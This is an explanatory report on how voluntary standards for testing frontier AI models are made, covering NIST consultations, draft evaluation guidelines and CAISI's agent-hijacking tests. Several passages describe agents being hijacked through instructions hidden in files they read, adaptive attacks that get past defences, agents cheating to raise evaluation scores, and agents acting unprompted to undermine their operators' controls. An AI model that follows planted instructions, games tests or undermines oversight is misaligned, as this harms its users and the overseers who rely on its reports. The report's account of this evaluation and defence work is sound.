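# Voluntary standards for evaluating frontier AI models: how they are made and whether they can keep pace

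## What voluntary standards are and what evaluating a frontier model involves

A voluntary standard is a written set of technical rules that interested parties have agreed on and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Existing standards cover paper sizes, screw threads and shipping containers. Governments, companies and researchers now want similar documents for testing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. An evaluation is a planned measurement of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what somebody could make it do. Testers often choose the details themselves, so two results for the same model may not be comparable. A standard could settle some of those details, but standards take a long time to write because they require broad agreement, and the models change within months.

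### What makes a document a standard

A standard is usually defined as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use". A test that one laboratory builds for one model and then discards does not qualify. The definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2004 and that remains in force. *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019), a guide for their national members, repeats it. A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", which is a demanding requirement for a field as young as frontier evaluation.

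ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, but it comes close in practice, according to Hallensleben (2025), who wrote *Generative AI and international standardization* as chair of the European committee on AI standards. He reports that no exact threshold exists, that work on a draft continues until most stakeholders can agree, and that participants generally take "most" to mean nearly all.

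An organisation with formal procedures for reaching this kind of agreement is a standards development organisation, or SDO. The US government has its own account of what those procedures must include, in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a policy on how federal agencies use standards. A voluntary consensus standard, in the circular's sense, comes out of a process with five attributes:

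- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: participants get adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to each other's objections, and a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- Appeals: somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure.
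- Consensus: general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

Most of these attributes make standards slower to develop. When the office revised the circular, it proposed requiring SDOs to offer meaningful opportunities to participate "at all stages", but it dropped that phrase after several commenters objected to the burden.

The two definitions also differ on who may write a standard. ISO and IEC require approval by a recognised body. The Office of Management and Budget looks at how an organisation works, regardless of where it is based.

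The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-written ones, but the exceptions are broad. An agency may decline a standard that would be "impractical", which the circular defines broadly to include inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, and it may write its own where no suitable standard exists. A federal office that wants to test a frontier model therefore does not have to wait for a standards development organization to finish its work.

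### Documents that go by the name

In ordinary talk "standard" covers several things that come about in quite different ways.

Agency guidelines are the quickest to produce, because one agency can write and issue them after whatever consultation it chooses. For example, ExecutiveGov reports that two security agencies and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recently released ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. A task group from a NIST consortium gave feedback on the practices, but this consultation fell well short of formal consensus.

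Formal standards go through an SDO's full procedure. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk. Both are also process standards, which set out how an organisation should plan, run and report its work but don't specify a test or a pass mark.

ISO and IEC also publish other documents, such as technical specifications, that have different approval criteria. One technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers the sources of unwanted bias in AI systems and ways to measure it statistically and treat it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, question how far it applies to large language models, since it was not written specifically for them. They also use "technical specification" more loosely, to mean the detailed document people need before they can act on a standard. For an evaluation, that document would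 be a test specification, which sets the tasks, conditions and scoring of a particular test.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can publish one, and it becomes "the standard" only if enough people use it. Industry groups and government institutes produce many documents and tests that, Roberts and Ziosi observe, often serve much the same purpose as formal standards. Some of the experts they interviewed cited this overlap as a reason few companies adopt formal standards.

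### Who writes them

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, issues guidelines, helps industry develop standards and tests frontier models through a small centre. The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

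The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official documents other than statutes. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, at least until Congress or the president replaces it. A federal guideline for "SI systems" therefore covers ordinary AI, and the phrase does not imply that anyone has measured superhuman ability. Agencies need not rewrite older documents, so both sets of terms will stay in use.

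ISO and IEC work together on AI through a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, take part and vote. It dates from 2018, and its members had settled most of its structure and programme by 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that are meant to support the EU's AI Act. In an article published in January 2025, Hallensleben reported that the committee had more than 140 experts and over 40 work items, and that an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 more experts sat on national committees that follow its work. None of the work items dealt with the specifics of generative AI at the time.

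IEEE, a professional society of engineers, also publishes standards. IEEE 7003, from 2024, describes processes for dealing with bias in algorithmic systems. Another project, P3419, is meant to produce criteria for evaluating large language models, so it is closer to model testing than most of the formal standards work.

### Standards that connect products and standards that limit harm

Companies agree on some standards without much prompting. Roberts and Ziosi, who borrow their categories from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, give the example of railway track, where no train can use a route whose sections differ in gauge. A firm that ignores the common gauge loses business, so it has its own reason to adopt it. Shared contracts and licences work similarly between organisations, though they are more a convenience than a necessity.

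Standards that limit harm to outsiders, such as pollution standards, are different because the firm that complies bears the cost while outsiders get most of the benefit. A competitor that skips the work may also get to market sooner. Firms therefore usually adopt such standards only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

Evaluation standards for frontier models belong mostly in this harm-limiting group. If a model helps somebody break into a hospital's network, much of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. The standards also have a connecting role, because a shared report format would let officials in one country read results from another and could spare a developer from repeating the same tests. That private benefit gives firms a reason to agree on common paperwork, but much less reason to agree on a demanding test.

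In other industries, a dominant buyer can insist that its suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because so many sectors use the same general-purpose models that no single buyer has much leverage. In their 50 interviews, experts described low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. The study is about fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it generalises to every other risk.

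Developers have shown some support for common testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. But backing a government tester demands less of a company than lending engineers to a committee for years. Hallensleben says the large AI companies are absorbed in competition and do not make standards work a priority for the engineers whose knowledge the committees need.

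### An evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's work on "agent hijacking" shows what standards could cover. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example reading a user's email and then editing a file. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's wishes.

The evaluator first chooses which property to measure. "Resistance to hijacking," for example, could mean resistance to a fixed list of known attacks or to an attacker who keeps adapting, and a model could do well on the first and badly on the second. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In a March presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers. CAISI therefore built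 a second system that measures how much effort it takes to find an attack that works.

The evaluator then prepares the tasks. A hijacking test needs ordinary office jobs, plausible files to do them with, and attacks planted among the files. CAISI used language models to generate thousands of realistic user files and data points. The evaluator must also decide who can see the tasks, since a developer who has them can train on them. One solution is to use sequestered data, which the testers hold back. A NIST testbed programme launched in July 2026 does this, according to ExecutiveGov.

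The tasks then need a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. For the hijacking tests, CAISI built an imitation of the Google Workspace office suite from scratch. Evaluators also have to decide how many steps the agent may take, which tools it gets, and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. The last choice depends on how much access the developer gives them. Under the agreements NIST describes, CAISI can examine some models before release, and developers waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. An outsider who tests the public product measures the model and its safeguards together rather than the model alone.

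A model can respond differently to the same input, so one attempt per task is weak evidence. CAISI's adaptive system uses an evolutionary search, a method that keeps the more successful attacks, varies them and tries again. A longer search has more chances to find an attack that works, so the search budget affects the result.

An agent can be scored on whether it carried out the planted instruction, but checking only the end result can miss what happened along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which only a reading of every step would reveal. Agents also cheat to raise their scores on standardised evaluations, and NIST has published research on how they do it.

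Last, the evaluator reports the results. A useful report includes the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the uncertainty. CAISI published a technical blog post on its first hijacking experiments in January 2025 and released its improved code so that others could repeat the work. In mid-2026, however, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre did not stop publishing entirely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026.

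The US definition of a standard covers all of this, because it includes definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures and formats for exchanging information. The division below is a judgement about how long each rule would stay useful, and people in the field would classify some rules differently.

| Step | What a standard could fix for years | What would probably need frequent revision |
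|---|---|---|
| Choose the property | Terms, and a duty to state what the test measures and for which decision | The list of capabilities that matter most |
| Choose tasks | How to sample, check and protect tasks | The tasks themselves |
| Set up the harness | Which settings to record and disclose | The exact tools, prompts and limits |
| Run | Rules for repeating attempts and for stopping | The strength of the attacks and the size of the budget |
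| Score | How to count successes, inspect logs and state uncertainty | Any pass mark tied to current models |
| Report | Contents and format | Details of new kinds of system |

The middle column describes a process standard and the right-hand column a test specification. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards, which state a required result and leave open how to achieve it. This policy doesn't make it easier to choose between the two types, because a required result such as "resists hijacking" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to test it.

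A process built on broad agreement may not settle these choices before they go out of date. Hallensleben points out that standards work in a new field usually starts only after research has become somewhat mature and stable, and he did not think generative AI had reached that point. Roberts and Ziosi would have SDOs keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical ones to more agile partner institutions. The committees would then not have to keep up with the newest problems, which they may well be unable to do. But this would leave the tasks, the harness and the attack budget, which can determine whether a model looks safe, to documents that have not gone through the consensus process.

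## Requests for information, draft plans and workshops

Before a committee can debate the text of a standard, someone has to decide which subjects are ready for one and find out what practitioners already do. In the United States, NIST does much of this early work, collecting views through requests for information, published drafts and workshops.

A request for information, or RFI, is a public notice in which an agency asks questions before it has drafted anything. Companies, researchers and members of the public send written answers by a deadline, and staff read them for facts, examples and warnings. When an agency publishes a draft plan, it has already chosen a structure and a position, so readers comment on particular sentences and the agency revises the text. A workshop lets staff question people directly and hear them disagree with each other. Staff usually write a report afterwards,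 which may propose further work but is not binding.

NIST can go ahead even if fifty letters make the same objection, whereas a standards committee can't easily override sustained opposition from an important interest. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST promised to consider all relevant comments but said only that they "may inform" its work. It can also adopt an idea that only one person suggested. This saves the time a committee would spend reaching agreement, but readers of a final text usually can't tell who asked for an addition.

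### The 2019 federal plan

NIST went through the whole sequence in 2019. An executive order of 11 February required the Commerce Department to produce, through NIST, a plan for federal involvement in AI standards. The plan was due at the White House on 10 August (MeriTalk, 2019).

NIST (2019) published a request for information on 1 May and held a workshop on 30 May. It had already outlined the plan before the workshop, in its *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019), dated 24 May. The full draft came out on 2 July with its executive summary still marked "to be added", and readers had until 19 July to comment. NIST says more than 40 organisations commented. It submitted the final plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August, 100 days after the request for information.

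NIST had only three weeks between the close of comments and the final text, and most of the changes were small. The July draft listed robustness and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and noted that people were still debating the list. In the final version, NIST removed both characteristics and the note, and added resiliency, objectivity and accountability. It also changed "trustworthy" in several places to "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", the executive order's wording. The passage about which topics were ready for standards hardly changed.

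Some individual suggestions can be traced from one text to the other. The US Department of Homeland Security sent NIST a list of line edits (DHS, 2019). Its reviewers wanted a sentence about tools for the "development and adoption" of AI to mention maintenance as well, but NIST didn't add it. They also wanted documented use cases to cover the risk to individuals. NIST didn't use their wording, but it added that use cases should explain the practical implications for people an AI system may affect. Somebody else may have made the same point, so this match doesn't prove that the department's comment caused the change.

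The plan named nine areas for standards work. NIST thought some were "more primed for standards development", including terminology, data, metrics, and methods for testing performance and reporting results. It considered safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, to be still at a formative stage and in need of research first.

The plan treated benchmarks and test datasets mainly as tools to accompany standards. NIST's example was the Text Retrieval Conference, a programme it started in 1992 to give researchers common data for comparing search methods. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019. NIST was pleased with the results of this programme and similar ones in robotics, but noted that each covered a single domain and that AI would need tests across many more.

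### NIST AI 100-5 and its readiness tiers

Five years later NIST followed much the same steps with an international plan, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for. NIST put out a request for information that December, and more than 65 of the responses dealt with AI standards. It also held listening sessions with governments, businesses, academics and civil society groups before it released a draft. Comments on the draft were due in June (NIST, 2024). NIST released the final version, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5), on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Standards* page.

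| Step | 2019 federal plan | 2024 global plan |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 11 February 2019 | October 2023 |
| Request for information | 1 May 2019 | December 2023 |
| Draft | 2 July 2019 | 29 April 2024 |
| Comments close | 19 July 2019, after 17 days | 2 June 2024, after 34 days |
| Final plan | 9 August 2019 | 26 July 2024 |
| Close of comments to final plan | 3 weeks | Just under 8 weeks |
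| Order to final plan | Just under 6 months | About 9 months |

NIST received 57 comments on the 2024 draft. Its list of submitters includes trade associations such as BSA and the Business Roundtable, several individuals, and the campaign group Control AI. NIST also discussed the draft with its AI Safety Institute Consortium.

At least one change affected how standards relate to law. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) quoted a line from the April draft saying that some AI standards "will be required by government regulations". In the July text, NIST changed "will" to "may". It also renamed its middle group of topics, previously those "requiring more scientific work", to include a lack of "maturity", which better fits topics that need other standards first rather than more research.

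To sort the topics, NIST considered whether experts had identified a clear need, how much international involvement would help, what there was to gain from speed, and whether the science was there to build on. It applied these criteria by judgement, without scores, and arrived at three tiers:

- Urgently needed and ready for standardisation: terminology, testing methods and metrics, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency between organisations, training-data practices, and incident response.
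- Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity: the energy use of models, conformity assessment (checking that somebody has followed a standard), and datasets for testing and evaluation.
- Needed, but requiring significant foundational work: explaining what models do, arranging how people and AI systems work together, and comparing AI hardware.

NIST put testing methods in the top tier but didn't consider all of them ready. For simplicity, it kept each topic under one heading, even when some parts were less mature than others. It thought there was enough research on tests for bias and on methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as ways to demonstrate construct validity. It thought more work might be needed on red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), tests of a model's effects on people in realistic settings, measures of how well safeguards hold up, and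 the choice of methods for safety risks.

Most items on this less mature list are things people want from a frontier evaluation. For the agent hijacking tests described earlier, a standard could have required evaluators to show that their test measured resistance to attack, but NIST did not yet see a firm basis for standardising the attacks themselves. Standardising the planted tasks would also have had to wait, because NIST thought that people could settle on common datasets only after agreeing what to test and how.

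Between the two plans, several topics moved and others stayed where they were:

| Topic | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | More ready than most | Urgent and ready, with newer terms still to settle |
| Testing methods | More ready than most | Urgent and ready in part |
| Test datasets | Tools to accompany standards | More work needed first |
| Risk management | Formative | Urgent and ready |
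| Security | Formative | Urgent and ready in part |
| Explainability | Formative | Significant foundational work needed |
| Safety | Formative | Tests for safety risks need more study |

Risk management had advanced because organisations had since written documents on it. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the two ISO/IEC standards on managing AI and its risks followed. NIST said process documents like these were especially important while metrics for judging performance were missing, so the slow progress on measurement was a reason to standardise management first.

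Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found the tiers useful. She told Miller that people had called for AI standards for years without making clear what the standards would cover. The tiers gave them a list of subjects to argue about and a rough idea of how far along each one was.

These exercises didn't delay decisions much in 2019 or 2024, since a White House order set the timetable both times. The 2019 consultation took 100 days, including the drafting, and the 2024 one took less than eight months. NIST would have needed some of that time to write a plan even without consulting anyone. It also had reason to be cautious, because a standard written too early may not fit the technology. But the process produced a plan and no standard, and tests for safety risks were still not ready five years after NIST first called the subject formative.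 This was mostly because the research was immature, and a shorter comment period would not have changed that.

A ranking of readiness also goes out of date, and NIST acknowledged that the tiers might need reassessment. In April 2025 it issued a new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) with only "minor editorial updates", so it had not re-ranked anything nine months after the first edition.

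### The request for information on AI agents

CAISI's request on the security of AI agents dealt with a much narrower subject. The centre published it in the Federal Register on 8 January 2026 and closed it on 9 March. According to NIST's announcement of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and contribute to CAISI's own research and evaluations of agents. CAISI could therefore use a good suggestion in its own tests even if no guideline included it.

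NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software. It excluded ordinary chatbots, as well as the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Its 24 main questions fell under five headings:

- threats to agents, and how these are changing
- security practices, from training a more resistant model to requiring a person's approval
- ways to assess the security of a particular agent
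- limits on the places where agents operate, and monitoring of what they do there
- research needs, government collaboration and the approaches of other countries.

Several of the questions were about how mature a method was in research and in practice, which NIST would need to know to place it in a readiness tier. The request also covered harm caused by agents that nobody has attacked, such as an agent that exploits a loophole in its instructions.

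CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. It also warned that NIST would post all relevant comments without redaction. Publishing the comments opens the process to scrutiny, but it also gives companies good reason to leave out weaknesses they know about and haven't fixed. A public docket is therefore probably the wrong place to ask for the most sensitive findings about agents.

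In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments but gave no total for all comments. One filing they link to has the docket number 0532, which suggests that many more people wrote in. However, docket numbers can also cover notices, duplicates and submissions that the agency never posted, so this number is not a reliable count of comments.

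The two authors link to about 70 filings, roughly three-quarters of them from companies and business associations. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all responded, as did banks, security vendors, defence contractors and consultancies. Only five filings came from universities or their research centres, including CSET. The California Privacy Protection Agency and Japan's national body on SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards, also took part.

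#### Where the filers agreed and differed

The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and CSET were among those who wanted NIST to add supplements for agents to documents such as its Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of security controls. A supplement is quicker to write than a new framework, and many organisations already use the originals. This approach also suits companies that have spent money complying with the existing frameworks.

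Filers also broadly agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Several argued that training a model to refuse hidden instructions isn't enough, and wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as software that blocks a payment regardless of the model's output. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, cited attacks that adapt to defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. A test of the model's refusals alone would therefore miss much of what protects a well-designed agent, and might make a badly designed one look safer than it is.

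Filers agreed less on the details. Many wanted each agent to have a verifiable identity and limited permissions, but several promoted their own methods. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service based on them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Trade associations asked for guidance that was voluntary and not prescriptive.

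In the requests most relevant to evaluation, Google asked for benchmarks made for agents, and researchers at Princeton University asked for protocols for measuring reliability. The researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the upper end of that range, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure, and would have to repeat the test after any significant change to the model.

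#### Whether large firms dominate

Companies dominated this docket by number, but that is a poor measure of their influence because the agency doesn't decide by counting comments. Wallsten and Lam think one interest is unlikely to capture the process for now. The filers sell different parts of an agent system, including models, cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools, and no part is so concentrated that one firm's preferences could define the framework. A model developer and a security vendor disagree about whose product should stop an attack, so NIST hears some of the objections to each view.

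Yet the same authors warn that the outcome could still favour a single firm. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, everybody else would have to build to it, and that company would gain a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only filer to raise the problem directly. It worried that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

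These two arguments are compatible. A varied docket makes it harder for one company to control what NIST hears, but NIST may still pick a winner, even with good technical reasons. The guidance would be voluntary, but that does not help much. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their own requirements.

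NIST could reduce the risk with a performance standard. For example, the standard might require operators to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions within a set time, without specifying which identity system they use. Small firms would still have to pay for the testing.

Most of the filers build, sell or use agents. People whom a failing agent might harm are barely represented, except through public bodies and a few non-profit groups. The firms that develop the most capable models also hold much of the evidence on how those models fail. NIST can check some of their statements in its own tests, but it can't consider evidence it doesn't receive.

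#### What followed

When Wallsten and Lam published their review on 2 June, 85 days after the deadline, they still described NIST's guidance as under development. In the meantime, CAISI had launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST says is meant to ensure that people can adopt the next generation of AI with confidence and that it works securely and across different systems. In April CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, so the request didn't hold up the centre's testing. Organisations that wanted finished advice on securing agents had to wait, although they could read the filings.

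### Workshops

A written comment gives an organisation's considered position, often after lawyers have reviewed it. Workshops are better for finding out what people do in practice and where their methods fail. They are also selective, since participants need a free day and sometimes a travel budget.

NIST AI 800-4, published in the first half of 2026, covers current practices and challenges with AI systems after deployment. To produce it, NIST combined practitioner workshops with a systematic literature review. This is sensible because practitioners can describe problems that nobody has written up yet, and NIST can use the literature to check whether their complaints are widespread or specific to the workshop participants. A report also suits a subject whose methods are still unsettled, because it can record disagreements that a standard would have to resolve.

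The workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026 was much larger. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST and CAISI to work with AI and cybersecurity specialists on how to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST invited developers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure, academics and officials. The programme included presentations, a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved, and breakout sessions on what works and what doesn't.

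According to the slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management*, NIST already planned to produce updated advice on cyberattacks against AI systems and recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where national security or public safety is at stake. It then asked participants whether they needed anything else.

More than 400 people attended the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The bulletin announcing the workshop report, IR 8621, was sent on 2 November, just over five and a half months after the event. NIST and two security agencies had released the related voluntary practices on agent incidents in October, about five months after the workshop.

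The report's main proposal is close to what NIST had brought to the workshop. MeriTalk reports that the agency intends to update SP 800-61, its core guide to incident response, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm is only a possibility. Anthropic and Microsoft had argued to NIST in the agent docket that existing incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

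Participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than the people responding to them. They also pointed out that investigators need records of an agent's prompts, outputs and use of tools, but that those records may contain sensitive information. Evaluators face a similar problem when they want to publish logs so that others can check a result.

NIST plans to consult further on these points. It wants to set up a community of interest on incident management and a new task group in its AI consortium. In the task group, organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents would discuss monitoring and containment. Smaller groups could go into more depth than a meeting of 400 people. The task group's membership will matter, though, because few organisations run such agents on long tasks, and most of those that do are the agents' developers.

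There is more reason to call this delay than there was with the two standards plans. More than 15 months passed between the Action Plan and the bulletin, and NIST had identified the main lines of work before the workshop began. NIST spent some of that time learning things it would need to know for any useful guide, such as which records responders can obtain. But the road map in IR 8621 sets no deadlines for the documents it proposes, including the update to SP 800-61.

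## Draft evaluation guidelines and what public comment does to them

NIST usually uses what it learns from consultations to write an initial public draft, the first full version of a document that it opens to comment. Because the guidelines are its own, NIST can revise a draft, leave it alone or abandon it. Between July 2024 and November 2026, it published five drafts of the four documents that come closest to the testing of frontier models. None of the four documents seems to have been finalized by December.

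| Document | Subject | Draft published | Comments close | Comment period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | 26 July 2024; second draft 15 January 2025 | 15 March 2025 (second draft) | 59 days (second draft) | Second draft, no final version known |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 60 days | Initial draft, no final version known |
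| NIST AI 200-2 | A framework for building one's own evaluations | 7 August 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 60 days | Initial draft, comments closed |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 | 90 days | Open for comment |

Comment periods account for little of the time these drafts take. Readers had 60 days to comment on AI 800-2, and about eight months after that period closed, NIST had apparently not published a final text. When NIST announced the draft, it set no deadline for the final version.

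### Two drafts on misuse

AI 800-1 covers dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people could also use to cause harm. It advises developers on managing the risk of deliberate misuse. NIST released the first draft in July 2024, on the same day as its global plan for AI standards. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published the second draft just under six months later.

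In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had sent comments earlier, welcomed the draft's fuller guidance for the different organisations in the AI supply chain and its added detail on what should happen at each stage of a model's life. The group also noted that several changes were in line with its earlier feedback. As with the Department of Homeland Security's line edits in 2019, the match doesn't prove that the feedback caused the changes.

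SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had other worries about the first draft. It wanted the institute to check that its recommendations were practical and did not create new risks, and it warned that very strict advice could hold back open-source developers in particular. Covering more of the supply chain makes the guidance more complete, but it doesn't obviously make the practices easier for a small open-source project to follow.

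The two drafts and the second comment period took nearly eight months, and the text was still a draft at the end. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for the document, lists no final version, although NIST last updated the page in January 2025. The administration changed five days after the second draft came out, which may well have affected what happened to the document more than the comments did. NIST has not disowned the document, and AI 800-2 lists it as a reference.

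### What AI 800-2 asks of an evaluator

CAISI based AI 800-2 on its work testing frontier models with American developers and on NIST's measurement research. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model or agent a set of tasks and grades the answers, often with help from another language model. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. CAISI also invited comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists.

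The practices fall into three groups, in the order in which an evaluator would do the work.

#### Objectives and benchmarks

The evaluator first defines the purpose of the evaluation and then selects benchmarks that suit it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model makes cyberattacks more likely. "Cyber capability" is too vague to test, so the evaluator might narrow it to finding certain kinds of flaw in source code, and write down what this leaves out. The evaluator can judge whether an existing benchmark fits only after doing this.

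NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft, describes this step more fully. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, that works on methods for measuring advanced AI. It advises evaluators to read some of the test items where they can, to record what each benchmark is meant to measure and how well it does so, and to check for saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Evaluators should also consider contamination, which occurs when a model scores higher than it would on unseen questions because it has trained on the test questions or on others in the same format.

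#### Running the evaluation

The second group covers the protocol (all the procedures the evaluator follows during the test), tracking the results and debugging. NIST gives four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity (whether the result would hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation (adjusting the set-up so the model performs as well as it can).

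These principles can conflict. If one model does best when the prompt tells it to plan first, and another does best without that instruction, an evaluator who gives both the same prompt will underestimate one of them. An evaluator who tunes the prompt for each model estimates each one's ability more accurately, but has to do more work and no longer tests them under identical conditions. Tuning too closely to the test can also make the score overstate the model's ability.

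NAAIMES sensibly recommends always scoring every model the same way, but letting the purpose of the evaluation determine how closely the prompts and settings should match. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, the evaluator can change the prompts between runs, provided they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

#### Analysis and reporting

The third group deals with statistical uncertainty, sharing details and data, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reported that NIST had also released AI 800-3, a separate publication on the statistics.

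An evaluator who followed all three groups would end up with a record of:

- the objective, and the reasons for choosing these benchmarks
- the protocol settings, such as the number of attempts per task
- the uncertainty in the results, and where it comes from
- the scores on individual items as well as the totals
- the limits on what anyone can conclude.

NIST labels some practices as emerging, including measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts of what the model did. The label is useful in a young field because NIST can describe a promising method without presenting it as settled. CAISI asked commenters which other practices the label should cover.

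#### Where benchmarks don't fit, and what NIST leaves open

NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and the draft includes a table to help evaluators decide when they need another method. NIST considers benchmarks most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. NAAIMES adds that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to measure. It recommends that evaluators check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

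Its guide also excludes several kinds of evaluation, including red-teaming, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These evaluations address much of what people want to know about a frontier model's dangers. For instance, a high score on a biology benchmark doesn't show whether a novice could act on the model's answers.

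AI 800-2 is closer to a process standard than to a test specification, since it does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score counts as safe. Two laboratories could follow every practice and still publish results that nobody can compare, because they chose different tests. The advantage is that the document won't go out of date whenever a benchmark does.

NAAIMES published its guide in July 2026, less than six months after the NIST draft, and linked to that draft because it was the version available. Evaluators can evidently use a voluntary guideline before it is final. But NIST may still change the wording in response to comments, and guides based on the draft might then not match the final version.

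### What commenters asked for

Academics and civil society groups published several of the comments themselves. They generally approved of the draft's structure and wanted NIST to do more with it.

#### Reliability

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by technology policy and AI researchers at Princeton University, is about reliability. It argues that evaluators look almost exclusively at accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, and so miss much of what a user needs to know.

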